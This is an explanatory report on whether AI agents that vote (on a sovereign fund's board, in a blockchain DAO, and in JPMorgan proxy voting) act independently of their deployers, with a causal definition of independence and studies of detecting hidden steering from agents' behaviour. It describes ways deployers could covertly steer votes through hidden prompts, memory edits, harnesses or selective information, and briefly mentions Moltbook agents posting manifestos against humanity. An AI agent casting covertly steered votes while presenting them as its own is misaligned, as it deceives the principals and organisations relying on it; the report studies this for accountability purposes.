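# Can anyone verify that an AI agent votes independently of its deployer?

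## What would it mean for an AI agent's vote to be its own?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can read documents, operate other software and carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Some agents now vote. SKAI, an AI system, has a seat and a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, and agents from a project called Event Horizon vote in organisations that run on blockchains. The people behind such agents sometimes describe them as independent, often without saying of what. An agent that holds the only key to its vote might still take orders, and one that takes no orders might still work from standing instructions that somebody wrote to suit themselves. It takes different evidence to show that an agent alone holds its key, that it takes no orders and that it is free of such instructions, and it is easy to mistake proof of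 one for proof of another.

### The parties and the ballot

The model developer trains the language model. The deployer, or operator, turns the model into an agent by configuring it, connecting it to a voting system and keeping it running. The principal is the person or group on whose behalf the agent votes. One company can be both developer and deployer. A person who runs an agent to cast their own votes is both deployer and principal, and has little reason to want the agent to be independent of its deployer. The question of independence matters when the deployer and the principal are different parties.

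*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the party that keeps an agent running and can shut it down from the party whose authority the agent acts under. These can easily be different parties. When a vendor operates an agent for a customer, the customer can withdraw the agent's authority to act in the customer's name, and the vendor can shut the agent down. For voting, the important part of that authority is the mandate, the standing instructions that the agent supposedly follows when it votes.

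Shareholders elect directors and vote on proposals at meetings that few of them attend. Most therefore vote by proxy, which means authorising someone else, often a member of the company's management, to cast their votes as marked on a card. Most American investors hold their shares through a broker or bank. The US government's investor guide *Shareholder Voting* explains that these investors fill in a voting instruction form, and the broker then casts the vote with the company. An AI agent can fill in the form instead of the investor, or vote instead of a fund manager who votes for thousands of investors.

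Boards have stricter rules. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, so software can advise a Delaware board but cannot join it. A majority of all the directors normally makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can carry a motion on a board of seven if only four directors attend. Directors also cannot send someone else to vote for them, according to *Directors Cannot Vote By Proxy at Board Meetings*, a guide on an incorporation firm's website.

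A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a body whose members govern shared money or software through votes on a blockchain. Its rules are written into a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and usually also holds the funds. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* describes a common design. Voting power comes from tokens, but token holders must name a delegate, who can be themselves, before it can be used. The delegate then votes for or against a proposal, or abstains, by sending a message from their account. If enough voting power is used (many DAOs require 4% of all tokens) and the votes in favour outnumber those against, anyone can trigger the contract to carry out the decision, often after a delay. The contract identifies voters by their accounts, and anyone who has an account's private key can vote from it. In some DAOs, people carry out the result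 themselves or can block it. *What is a DAO?*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, describes DAOs where five to twenty trusted members pay out the money from a shared wallet, and one, Nouns, whose founders can veto a result.

### Where a deployer can act on a vote

A deployer influences an agent's votes by choosing its model, and can influence them further by training that model on the deployer's own examples. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) report in *Trustless Autonomy*, a study of agents that hold their own keys and assets, that a few hours of extra training can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Biasing a model's votes on one kind of ballot would take less work than that.

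The system prompt comes next. It is the text that the deployer gives the model before any task, and outsiders usually never see it. It normally contains the mandate, but it might also contain a sentence that the principal has never read. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that they carry from one task to the next. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which agents debate on behalf of absent users, each working from such a memory. Because the memory feeds everything the agent contributes, one edit changes its behaviour in every debate at once. Habermolt's users edit the memory to correct their agents, but a deployer with the same access to a voting agent could use it for other purposes.

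A deployer can also change an agent's vote in less obvious ways than instructing it, such as choosing which reports it reads or disconnecting the search tool that would have found a missing one. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats an agent's access to information as a limit on what it can do, on a par with its permissions. The vote also depends on the harness, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software that runs the model in a loop and executes its tool calls. The model's answer has to pass through the harness to become a vote, and a harness can drop the answer or send a different one.

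The chain ends with custody (control of the key or password that casts the vote), the power to override, and the power to switch the agent off. In OpenZeppelin's standard set-up, only votes in favour and abstentions count towards the quorum, so switching off an agent that was about to vote yes can defeat a proposal that had a majority. Hu and colleagues point out that the company hosting the underlying model can also halt an agent by banning an account.

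The usual measurements of an agent's autonomy capture none of these levers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the prevailing definition of autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without the user's involvement. An agent that never pauses for approval therefore counts as highly autonomous even if its deployer wrote all its preferences. Hu and colleagues add a stronger notion, sovereignty, for an agent that no higher power can override. Sovereignty would rule out control through custody or the off switch. But they also trace the identity and behaviour of current agents to fixed prompts, memory and surroundings, so whoever wrote the prompts could still influence how a sovereign agent votes.

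### Four senses of independence

An agent has independence of custody if nobody else can cast its vote, and independence of instruction if nobody tells it how to vote on the item at hand. American securities regulation treats both kinds of control as voting power. Its rule on who counts as the owner of a share, eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner*, defines voting power to include "the power to vote, or to direct the voting of," the security. Someone who only tells the holder of a vote how to cast it therefore has voting power too.

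Independence of interest holds if the deployer gains nothing from the outcome, or if its gain has no effect on the vote. Company law relies heavily on interests, presumably because a stake in a contract is easier to establish than a motive. Under the Delaware Code, a director has a material interest in a deal if it offers a benefit that the company and its stockholders do not generally share, and that one would reasonably expect to impair the director's objectivity. The deal can still stand if, for example, the disinterested directors approve it in good faith knowing the material facts, or if it is shown to be fair. Nomination by an interested person is not in itself evidence against a director under the statute. That seems right for people, who can vote against the wishes of whoever nominated them, but it transfers badly to an AI agent because its deployer can still edit the system prompt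 just before the vote.

The fourth sense is judgement, meaning that the agent would vote the same way whatever the deployer wanted. This is probably what most people understand by "independent", and British law requires something similar of human directors. The *Companies Act 2006* requires them to exercise independent judgment, and its official notes explain that they must not subordinate their powers to the will of others. Judgement is harder to pin down than custody or instruction, which concern what people can do or have done, because it depends on what would have happened if the deployer had wanted something else.

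### A formal statement

Let b be the ballot, m the mandate, D the deployer's wish about the outcome and V the agent's vote. The vote is independent in the sense of judgement if

P(V | b, m, do(D = d)) is the same for every d.

P stands for probability, which the condition uses because a language model can answer the same ballot differently on different runs. The condition is met when, for a given ballot and mandate, the chance of a yes vote is the same whether the deployer wants a yes, wants a no or has no preference. It applies to each ballot separately. An agent can meet it on ninety-nine routine ballots and fail it on one, and that one tends to be a ballot the deployer cares about.

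The "do" comes from the mathematics of cause and effect. *External Validity* (2015) defines do(x) as removing whatever normally determines a variable, giving it a fixed value and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Here it means setting the deployer's wish and seeing what happens to the vote. This is different from observing the wish and the vote together, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns against confusing action with observation. Suppose the deployer likes well-argued proposals and the agent votes for them. The two will nearly always agree, yet reversing the deployer's wish might not change any votes. Conversely, an agent could disagree with its deployer on most ballots but be controlled by it on the two or three that involve money.

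In the formula, b must cover only the ballot that the organisation put to the vote and the material it supplied, and m must cover only the mandate that the principal knows about. If b also covered documents that the deployer picked out for the agent, or if m covered a private instruction in the system prompt, the formula would hold the deployer's steering constant, and a steered vote would count as independent.

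Equal probabilities can also hide a dependence. Suppose an agent tosses a coin, then follows the deployer's wish on heads and defies it on tails. The chance of a yes vote is one half whatever the deployer wants, but every vote depends on the deployer's wish. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a stricter definition that compares outcomes within the same situation, here the same toss, and would classify this agent's votes as dependent. No deployer has much reason to steer an agent this way, so the looser definition is enough for most purposes.

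Pearl's paper is more useful for explaining why the formula includes m. A total effect is everything that follows from changing a cause, while a direct effect is what remains when the variables in between are held fixed. Pearl's example is hiring discrimination, which an American court framed as whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Race may also have affected the applicant's qualifications, but the parties are not litigating that path. In the formula, the mandate plays the role of the qualifications. The deployer's wish may have shaped the mandate, which shapes the vote, and holding m constant excludes that path. If an examiner sets both the wish and the mandate, the condition amounts to what Pearl calls a zero "controlled direct effect", meaning that the expected vote under wish d and mandate m equals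 the expected vote under some other wish and the same m.

Dropping the mandate m gives a stricter standard, P(V | b, do(D = d)), under which the deployer can write whatever mandate its wish leads it to. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a definition of similar form for decisions about people, in which a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different demographic group.

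The weaker standard, independence relative to a mandate, is defensible. Every voter's criteria come from somewhere, and a principal who read and accepted the mandate has received what was offered. Similarly, under the *Companies Act 2006*, a director who acts as the company's constitution authorises does not breach the duty of independent judgment. Ferreira also holds that the origin of an agent's goals does not settle whether it is autonomous. But the deployer may have written the mandate, and a slanted mandate can read like a neutral one, so an agent can meet this standard and still favour the deployer. Checking the mandate for such a slant is a separate task that requires a close reading of the text and some knowledge of what the deployer owns.

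### One contract, five deployers

Suppose a DAO needs a firm to run its servers. Its members have delegated their votes to an agent whose mandate is to choose the cheapest bid that meets the technical specification. Two firms bid, Alder at $110,000 a year and Birch at $100,000. Both meet the specification, and the agent's deployer owns Alder. The motion on the ballot is to hire Alder, so an agent that follows its mandate votes no.

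| What the deployer does | Custody | Instruction | Interest | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot reach the agent's key, but adds "vote yes on Alder" to the system prompt | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Has a copy of the key and would never use it | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Gives the agent a report that Birch misses the specification and leaves out the correction | holds | holds | fails | fails |
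| Wrote a different mandate a year ago, preferring firms that have already served this DAO, and only Alder has | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Sold Alder last year, but likes the people there and leaves out the same correction | holds | holds | holds | fails |

In the second row the deployer stands to gain, but the gain doesn't affect the vote, so the vote still has independence of interest. The fourth row is awkward because the vote meets the formal condition, yet most members of the DAO would still feel cheated. The agent votes yes, and would still vote yes if the deployer had come to favor Birch the night before. The vote fails the stricter version without m, because a deployer that had owned Birch would have written a different mandate.

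Suppose the second row is changed so that Alder is the cheaper bidder and the agent votes yes on the merits. The deployer is ready to use its copy of the key if it dislikes the vote, but it is pleased and does nothing. Judgement still fails, because the deployer would have replaced the yes with a no if it had wanted Birch. Even a complete record of that day would show an honest agent, an honest vote and no interference.

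### Independent of the deployer, faithful to the principal

In a DAO, anyone who votes with other people's tokens is a delegate. Political theorists use the word more narrowly, for a representative who votes as the people they represent would have voted. They contrast the delegate with the trustee, who votes as he or she thinks best for those people. Edmund Burke argued for the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

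In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models as both delegates and trustees. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of a hundred imaginary Americans, then put policy proposals to four models. In the delegate condition, a model predicted how each person would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored how a yes and a no would each affect that person's welfare, for instance from 0 to 100 in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores, giving more or less weight to the distant future, and counted the option with the higher total as the vote. They also recorded each model's default, the answer it gave when no voter was specified.

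On contested issues, the trustee votes that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's default in all four models. The share of votes matching the default rose from 57% to 72% with Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% with GPT-4o. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On questions where experts largely agree, the same method brought votes closer to the expert view, which was also the models' default. The voters were simulated and nobody knows what was truly in their interest, so the figures cannot show that the trustees judged badly. They do suggest that a language model trustee's judgement comes to a fair extent from its training, and so from the model developer. A deployer who never interferes with such an agent therefore still influences its votes a good deal by choosing the model.

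Faithfulness to the principal needs its own definition. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) provides one for representatives meant to mirror the person they stand in for. An agent is a good representative if putting it in the person's place leaves the expected value of the group's decision unchanged, even if it doesn't reproduce the person's words. Its score is the largest gap in that value across a range of decision procedures. This test compares the agent with its principal, while a test for independence compares how the same agent behaves when the deployer wants different things.

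An agent can therefore be independent of its deployer without being faithful to its principal, or the reverse. One that votes at random is independent but represents nobody. One that always obeys its deployer is faithful to its principal as long as the two want the same thing. An agent acting as a trustee may depart from its principal's stated view and still be doing its job, so a vote against the principal's wishes is weak evidence that somebody steered it.

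Nobody appears to be steering the agents on Habermolt, but they may not represent anyone very closely either. Low and colleagues found that opinions the agents wrote from memory alone were more alike than those written after the user was interviewed on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 is a perfect match. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The researchers read this as a sign that the agents were expressing the model's leanings instead of the user's, though the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and similar wording is a rough proxy for poor representation. In a later essay, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys warn that an agent whose user never returns to correct it comes to reflect the firm that built its model.

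## Where do AI agents already vote, and who can change their votes?

AI systems now have some part in the votes of a state fund's board, a blockchain organisation and one of the world's largest asset managers. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund introduced its system as an independent director, the Event Horizon team describes its agents as representatives of the users who talk to them, and JPMorgan presents its system as a research tool for human voters. All three deployers have kept some way of changing the vote, and they have disclosed much of it in their own publications.

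### SKAI on the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns stakes in companies such as the telecoms operator Kazakhtelecom, and the Kazakh government is its only shareholder. On October 2, 2025, the fund presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the country's president. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), introduces SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* reported that SKAI would vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions. The board's decisions include whether to buy or sell a stake of 10% or more in another company, according to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), an analysis by the Central Asian law firm Unicase.

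The announcement does not specify what SKAI is independent of. A government notice about SKAI's first board meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), comes closest, claiming that the "accuracy and independence of SKAI's analytics" reduce the influence of human factors. That claim is about human error and bias in general and does not cover the people who run SKAI, who have a good deal of control over it.

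SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM, and the fund has loaded it with all the board's documents since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies, in what the fund calls a closed loop. The fund presents this as a security measure, and it probably makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with the system or read confidential papers. It also keeps outsiders from seeing the system prompt or knowing whether it changes between meetings.

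The fund has been inconsistent about whether SKAI is an independent director. It notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI had joined the board as one, according to Unicase. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of the fund's reporting for 2025, lists eight members and labels four of them, all people, as independent directors. It lists SKAI only as a member. The *Board of Directors* page on the fund's website had the same labels in August 2026. The difference matters because only independent directors sit on the fund's audit committee, which oversees risk controls and the independence of the auditors.

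The stock exchange, KASE, seems to count SKAI as a person. Its *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) gives a board of "six persons" just before SKAI joined. *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) gives "eight people" in December, after SKAI and one man had joined.

SKAI's vote is one of eight on the board and could affect a decision. The seven human members are the prime minister (who chairs the board), an assistant to the president, the fund's chief executive and four independent directors. If the first three supported a motion and the independent directors opposed it, the motion would fail by one vote without SKAI, and a yes from SKAI would make it a tie.

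The board oversees the fund's management. If the management's own staff configure SKAI, as seems likely, the managers can influence one of the eight votes on their own work. The fund's rules require board members to declare conflicts of interest and not to vote where they have one. SKAI seems to have nothing to declare, since it owns nothing and the interests at stake are its operator's. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reported a new head of the fund on December 1, 2026. If the new management reconfigured SKAI, people outside the fund probably wouldn't notice.

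Kazakhstan's company law, like Delaware's, allows only natural persons to be directors. When an association of minority shareholders objected to SKAI's appointment on this ground, the fund cited a special law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Unicase points out that this provision settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. The firm does not assess whether the appointment was lawful, only whether it puts the board's decisions at risk. Under the company law, a shareholder can challenge an improperly adopted decision in court, and so can a director who was absent or voted against it. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so a challenge would probably have to come from a director. Unicase still advises investors who do business with the fund's group to consider getting a written promise of compensation in case a court strikes down a decision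 in which SKAI took part.

Unicase's second point is that a court might regard SKAI's reliance on people as delegation, and directors in Kazakhstan may not delegate their duties. SKAI depends on people to upload its papers and configure its part in meetings, and somebody would have to sign its ballot when the board votes by absentee ballot. That person could also write a different vote on the ballot, so SKAI would have no independence of custody in absentee votes. The firm infers all this from what software cannot do, and does not report that anyone has signed for SKAI.

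The board first met with SKAI on October 17, 2025. *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* (Khodjayev, 2025) had reported that SKAI would take part in that meeting "under a testing regime". According to the government's notice, just after the prime minister stressed the importance of supporting domestic producers, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from them had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, up 75% on a year earlier, and were on track to exceed the plan. The notice doesn't mention a vote by SKAI.

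Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* adds that SKAI has participated in six board meetings, but its account of the digital director doesn't mention whether or how SKAI voted. The fund doesn't appear to have published any of SKAI's votes since then. Boards seldom publish how each director voted, so this doesn't suggest that the fund is hiding something. But anyone checking SKAI's independence would have no published votes to examine.

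SKAI may in practice be closer to an adviser than to a director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes it as a platform that the board has used since September 2025, and lists it alongside more than 35 agents for tasks such as procurement and hiring. The fund aims to make up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years. But an Al Jazeera article from September 2026, which the Dominican Republic Post reprinted as *Inside Kazakhstan’s push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), still describes SKAI as a board member with voting rights.

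### Borrowed votes in Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and holders of its ARB token govern it through Arbitrum DAO. In September 2024 the DAO agreed to lend Event Horizon the voting power of 7 million ARB from its treasury for one year. The loan was meant to let people with few tokens vote with borrowed ones. L2BEAT, a research group and DAO delegate, noted in May 2025 that Event Horizon's pool had become the 19th-largest delegate and owed almost all its voting power to the loan.

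Few people used it. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* (2026) reports 10 to 15 voters per proposal, against a target of 2,625 participants.

In 2025 the team moved all the pool's voting to AI agents. Event Horizon explained on the DAO's forum that a user tells an agent in general terms what they want from the DAO, and the agent then reads the discussions and votes on each proposal until the user tells it otherwise. Users created more than 120 agents in the first couple of weeks. By the team's count, turnout rose from about 30 to over 100 votes per proposal, while *Lessons Learned* gives 80 to 90 for the period after the change. Agents cast the additional votes, although the DAO had lent its tokens to get more people involved.

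The team wrote that each agent should faithfully represent its user, a real person or organisation, and that it did not want thousands of agents acting on their own. It did not claim that the agents were independent. It argued that 1,000 agents representing 1,000 people with 95% accuracy would be better than ten people voting for themselves with perfect accuracy.

The 95% was hypothetical, and the argument also depends on the kind of mistakes the agents make. At 95% accuracy, 50 of the 1,000 agents vote the wrong way. Random mistakes would largely cancel out, but if all 50 vote yes for users who wanted no, the margin shifts by 100 votes. Agents that share a language model and an operator will probably make some of their mistakes in the same direction, and an operator steering them would produce the same pattern. The team planned to measure accuracy by asking users after votes, and by assuming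 that people who kept their agent were satisfied with it. The second method would count people who had forgotten they had an agent as satisfied.

According to the post, Event Horizon could read every conversation between a user and an agent, intervene when an agent voted, and freeze groups of agents whose behaviour looked suspicious. Users could override their agent at any time, but only by telling it how to vote, so the override went through a system that the team could block.

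The team wanted these powers because someone, probably a delegate, had apparently voted in the pool through many accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. It hoped to identify such a person from similar conversations and shared internet addresses. It promised to report any freeze to the DAO with its reasons, and said users could appeal on the forum if they thought it had frozen their agents by mistake. It acknowledged that the new arrangement was more centralised, but argued that this was fair because users had paid nothing for their voting power and had no right to it if they behaved suspiciously.

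These were reasonable defences against a real problem, but they would also have let the team steer the pool. L2BEAT calls the pool a voting block, and a majority of the agents may have decided how the whole block voted. If so, with 51 agents in favour and 49 against, freezing three of the 51 would have reversed the result and moved 7 million votes to the other side. The team could have learned from the chats which three to freeze.

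The one outside check was a committee of key holders known as the MSS, which could veto the pool's votes. The team proposed to give the committee 22 hours after each vote closed and to alert it to suspicious cases, including close results. That would help against a Sybil attack, but it would be less useful against the deployer, because the committee would rely on the deployer for its alerts.

L2BEAT's challenge in May 2025 was about something else. It did not accuse the team of steering any agent. It objected that the DAO had approved an experiment in human participation and had never voted on the change to AI agents. L2BEAT had supported the original proposal and thought the change itself a good idea, but wanted the DAO to ratify it and to reconsider how many votes the pool should have in the meantime. It put three options to the members:

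- accept the change and keep lending the full 7 million ARB;
- accept the change and cut the loan to 100,000 ARB, enough for a meaningful delegate but not for one that could swing a vote;
- wind the project down and return the tokens to the treasury.

Voting was scheduled to run from May 29 to June 5. In the forum thread *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one delegate chose the third option, arguing that a change of this size needed the DAO's explicit approval. The delegate added that Event Horizon would be welcome to reapply with a formal proposal.

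According to *Lessons Learned*, the loan ran its full year, until around September 2025, so the members do not seem to have wound the project down in June. The project effectively ended when the DAO declined to renew the loan. The review doesn't give the June tally or the number of tokens still on loan at the end. At its peak, the platform had more than 200 agents.

The time limit gave the DAO a form of control that required no investigation. Members could refuse a renewal because they were unhappy with the arrangement, without showing that anybody had tampered with a vote.

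### Proxy IQ at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's asset management business manages about $4.3 trillion for its clients and votes the shares it holds for them. In January 2026 news broke that it would replace the proxy advisers it used for votes at American companies with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. Some commentary suggested that the AI would do the voting. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, wrote that the bank would "rely solely" on the platform. According to Fenwick's *AI is Coming for Proxy Advisory Firms* (2026), Proxy IQ would manage every aspect of the voting process. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Proxy IQ would also analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers.

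J.P. Morgan Asset Management's own *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), published in April, describes a more modest internal tool that supports the people who decide how to vote. AI helps to assess company filings, gather data and summarise research. The passage on these changes mentions AI summaries but no AI recommendations. The bank plans to develop the tool further, including its ability to execute votes, which suggests that in April the tool did not yet fully execute votes itself.

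People therefore make the final decision. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global Proxy Voting Guidelines* divide the work between proxy administrators, stewardship specialists and portfolio managers, with proxy committees above them. These people do not always agree, and in 2025 the bank voted some of its clients' shares one way and some another on 2,198 proposals. Before it voted for a Tesla pay plan worth up to $1 trillion, its specialists and investment teams met with the company four times.

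Few proposals can get that much attention. The bank voted on 100,672 proposals in 2025 and ended the year with 31 stewardship specialists, or about 3,200 proposals for each. Over a thousand investment professionals share the work, and many proposals are routine. Even so, many votes probably now rest on an AI summary that nobody compares with the original filing. If the summary omits an unfavorable fact about a director, the vote can change without anyone overriding another person's decision.

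When JPMorgan calls its voting decisions independent, it means independent of proxy advisers. It does not claim that Proxy IQ is independent of the bank, and clients have hired the bank to use its own judgement. But the bank's interests can differ from its clients', for instance when it votes shares in a company that is also a customer. JPMorgan still uses an outside adviser when there is a conflict of interest, so it does not treat an internal AI tool as a solution to that problem.

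The bank's published figures do not yet show what difference Proxy IQ has made. The bank stopped using outside research on American companies only on April 1, 2026, and in September 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Investment stewardship* page still gave activity statistics for 2025. The bank opposed management on about 10.5% of proposals that year. American funds must report their votes to the securities regulator each year, so the votes from spring 2026 should be on file there. Those filings record how a fund voted, but not what the AI told the person who decided.

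A change from 10.5% would be hard to interpret in any case, because the ballots change too. In 2025 the number of environmental and social shareholder proposals fell sharply, partly because the regulator made it easier for companies to leave them off the ballot. The bank's staff had also stopped seeing the proxy advisers' recommendations a year before they lost the advisers' research.

### Plans and a simulation

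NEAR, another blockchain project, plans to move from AI assistants to AI delegates and eventually to an AI chief executive, according to *Lessons Learned*. Its governance system, House of Stake, went live in late 2025 and gets its money from newly issued tokens, at 0.5% a year, which the review praises as a secure source of funding. But secure funding has a drawback if it means that AI delegates never have to ask the members for renewal. Arbitrum's members ended an arrangement they had not approved when it came up for renewal.

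In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed that people have personal AI agents that learn their preferences and vote on their behalf. Some people already do something similar. The political scientist Andrew Hall, for example, built a voting agent at home. Independence from the deployer becomes an issue only if a company runs such agents for its users, and most people would probably choose a company-run agent.

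The largest test of an AI voter so far was entirely simulated. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an agent on the small model GPT-4o-mini and had it vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Arbitrum. For each proposal, the agent gathered the text, forum discussion, market data, similar past proposals and the running vote tally, then chose one option and gave its reasons. Its choice matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average regular human voter.

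The researchers took this as support for using such agents as representatives in DAO votes. However, most of the proposals were easy to predict, with the winning option receiving 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winning option received 60% or less, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. The running tally made little difference to the high overall score. When the researchers withheld the tally and the discussion, the agent still matched 91.7% of outcomes.

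Agreement with past outcomes measures how well an agent predicts the majority. It does not test independence, because the study did not vary what the deployer wanted. If a deployer had secretly reversed the agent's vote on the 30 proposals the deployer cared about most, the agreement rate would have fallen by at most 0.9 percentage points, to about 91.6%, almost exactly what the agent scored without the tally. The rate could even have risen if the deployer had favoured the winning side on some of those proposals.

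The researchers' prompt told the agent to treat the tally as one piece of evidence and "make an independent choice" that maximises the organisation's long-term growth. The agent was therefore meant to be independent of the other voters, but not of its deployers, who had set its goal. Long-term growth is a sensible goal, but a DAO's members might prefer lower fees or a larger payout now. The researchers did publish the prompt, so anyone can read the goal and disagree with it.

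The table compares the three systems that organisations have put to use.

| System | What the deployer claimed | What it disclosed | Control it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKAI | An independent board member with a vote | The model, the computer and the number of meetings, but no votes | The papers SKAI reads, its configuration and hardware, and probably its absentee ballots |
| Event Horizon | Agents that represent their users | The team's powers over the agents | Reading chats, intervening in votes and freezing agents |
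| Proxy IQ | A tool that supports human voters | Voting guidelines, and voting totals from before the switch | The tool itself and the final decision on each vote |

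## Can an outsider tell from the agent's behaviour alone?

Votes in a DAO are usually public, so anyone can see how an agent voted, when, and sometimes what reasons it gave. Most research on how much an agent's public record reveals has looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. A human owner sets up each agent, which then posts and comments without further help, at least in theory. Within days the agents had produced manifestos against humanity and a religion about crustaceans, and people began to argue over whether the agents or their owners were responsible. Two papers from early 2026 gave seemingly opposite answers.

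### One action, two explanations

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that nobody can tell from a single post whether an agent acted by itself or followed its owner's private instructions. They give each post a hidden label, z, which is 0 if the agent produced the post by itself and 1 if a human directed it. An observer sees the text, time, community, upvotes and replies, but not the label. For any post with z = 0, the owner could have written a private instruction that leads to the same post, for example to write about that topic, in the style of that community, at around that time. The observer would see the same thing either way, so the label is non-identifiable. A better classifier would not help, because it would have the same data.

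Real instructions range from "be helpful" to exact dictation. The paper covers only these two extremes, on the grounds that an observer who cannot tell them apart cannot make finer distinctions either.

The researchers call their claim a conjecture. They support it by describing how to construct the instruction, and they assume that a system prompt can make an agent do anything it might do by itself. This assumption is debatable for a long and unusual post, but hardly debatable for a vote, because the instruction can be as short as "vote yes". If the agent also publishes its reasons, the deployer can instruct it to give good reasons.

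The construction shows only that a suitable instruction could exist, which doesn't make it likely that one did. Suppose one deployer in a hundred would steer its agent on a given ballot, and an unsteered agent goes against its mandate on 5% of ballots. If an agent then votes against its mandate and in its deployer's favour, the probability that the deployer steered it rises from 1% to about 17%. That is a reason to ask questions but far from proof. The result also depends on the assumed rate of one in a hundred, which nobody can get from the votes because a steered vote and an honest mistake look the same in the record.

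The conjecture assumes that the instructions are private and that the owner set them before the observer started watching. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that a platform could partly solve the problem by publishing its agents' system prompts. Someone with the agent's internal records, which an outsider lacks, could do better still. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is a forensic study of OpenClaw, the open-source software behind most Moltbook agents. It describes how an investigator can trace an action back through the session log and classify it as instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. Even a complete log may not settle every case, since a language model can respond to the same input in different ways.

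The one exception is when news breaks at a known moment and an agent responds sooner than a person could have written and sent an instruction. The agent then more likely acted by itself. A slow response shows nothing. This is little help with votes, because ballots tend to stay open long enough for a deployer to step in. Arbitrum's vote on the Event Horizon loan, for example, was due to last a week. Even an instant vote shows only that nobody typed an instruction after the ballot opened. The deployer could have written "vote yes on anything that benefits Alder" months earlier, or set up a second program that sends instructions within milliseconds.

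Agents sometimes reveal information about their owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched posts for telltale word patterns and found private information, such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity, in 26.8% of them. Such a leak can suggest that the owner gave the agent an instruction, but the absence of leaks doesn't show that there was none.

### The Moltbook timing study

A month earlier, Li (2026) had argued in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the timing of an agent's posts can show whether its owner prompted them. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at regular intervals, at first every four hours or more on Moltbook, to check the platform and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who prompts it at other times will make those intervals less regular.

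Li measured the rhythm of an agent's posting with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average gap is 4 hours. The gaps differ from it by 0, 0, 1 and −1, so the average squared difference is 0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.71, and the coefficient is 0.71/4 = 0.18. A second agent has gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours. Its average gap is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is 4.64 and its coefficient is 1.16. Li treats agents below 0.5, like the first, as autonomous and agents above 1, like the second, as human-influenced.

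Of 55,932 agents, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. The study classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. It ignored comments because an agent can also wake up to answer someone who mentions it.

Li then looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral themes, including the crustacean religion, and found that none was clearly autonomous. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the six agents had a known timing pattern. Just 15.3% of classified agents counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

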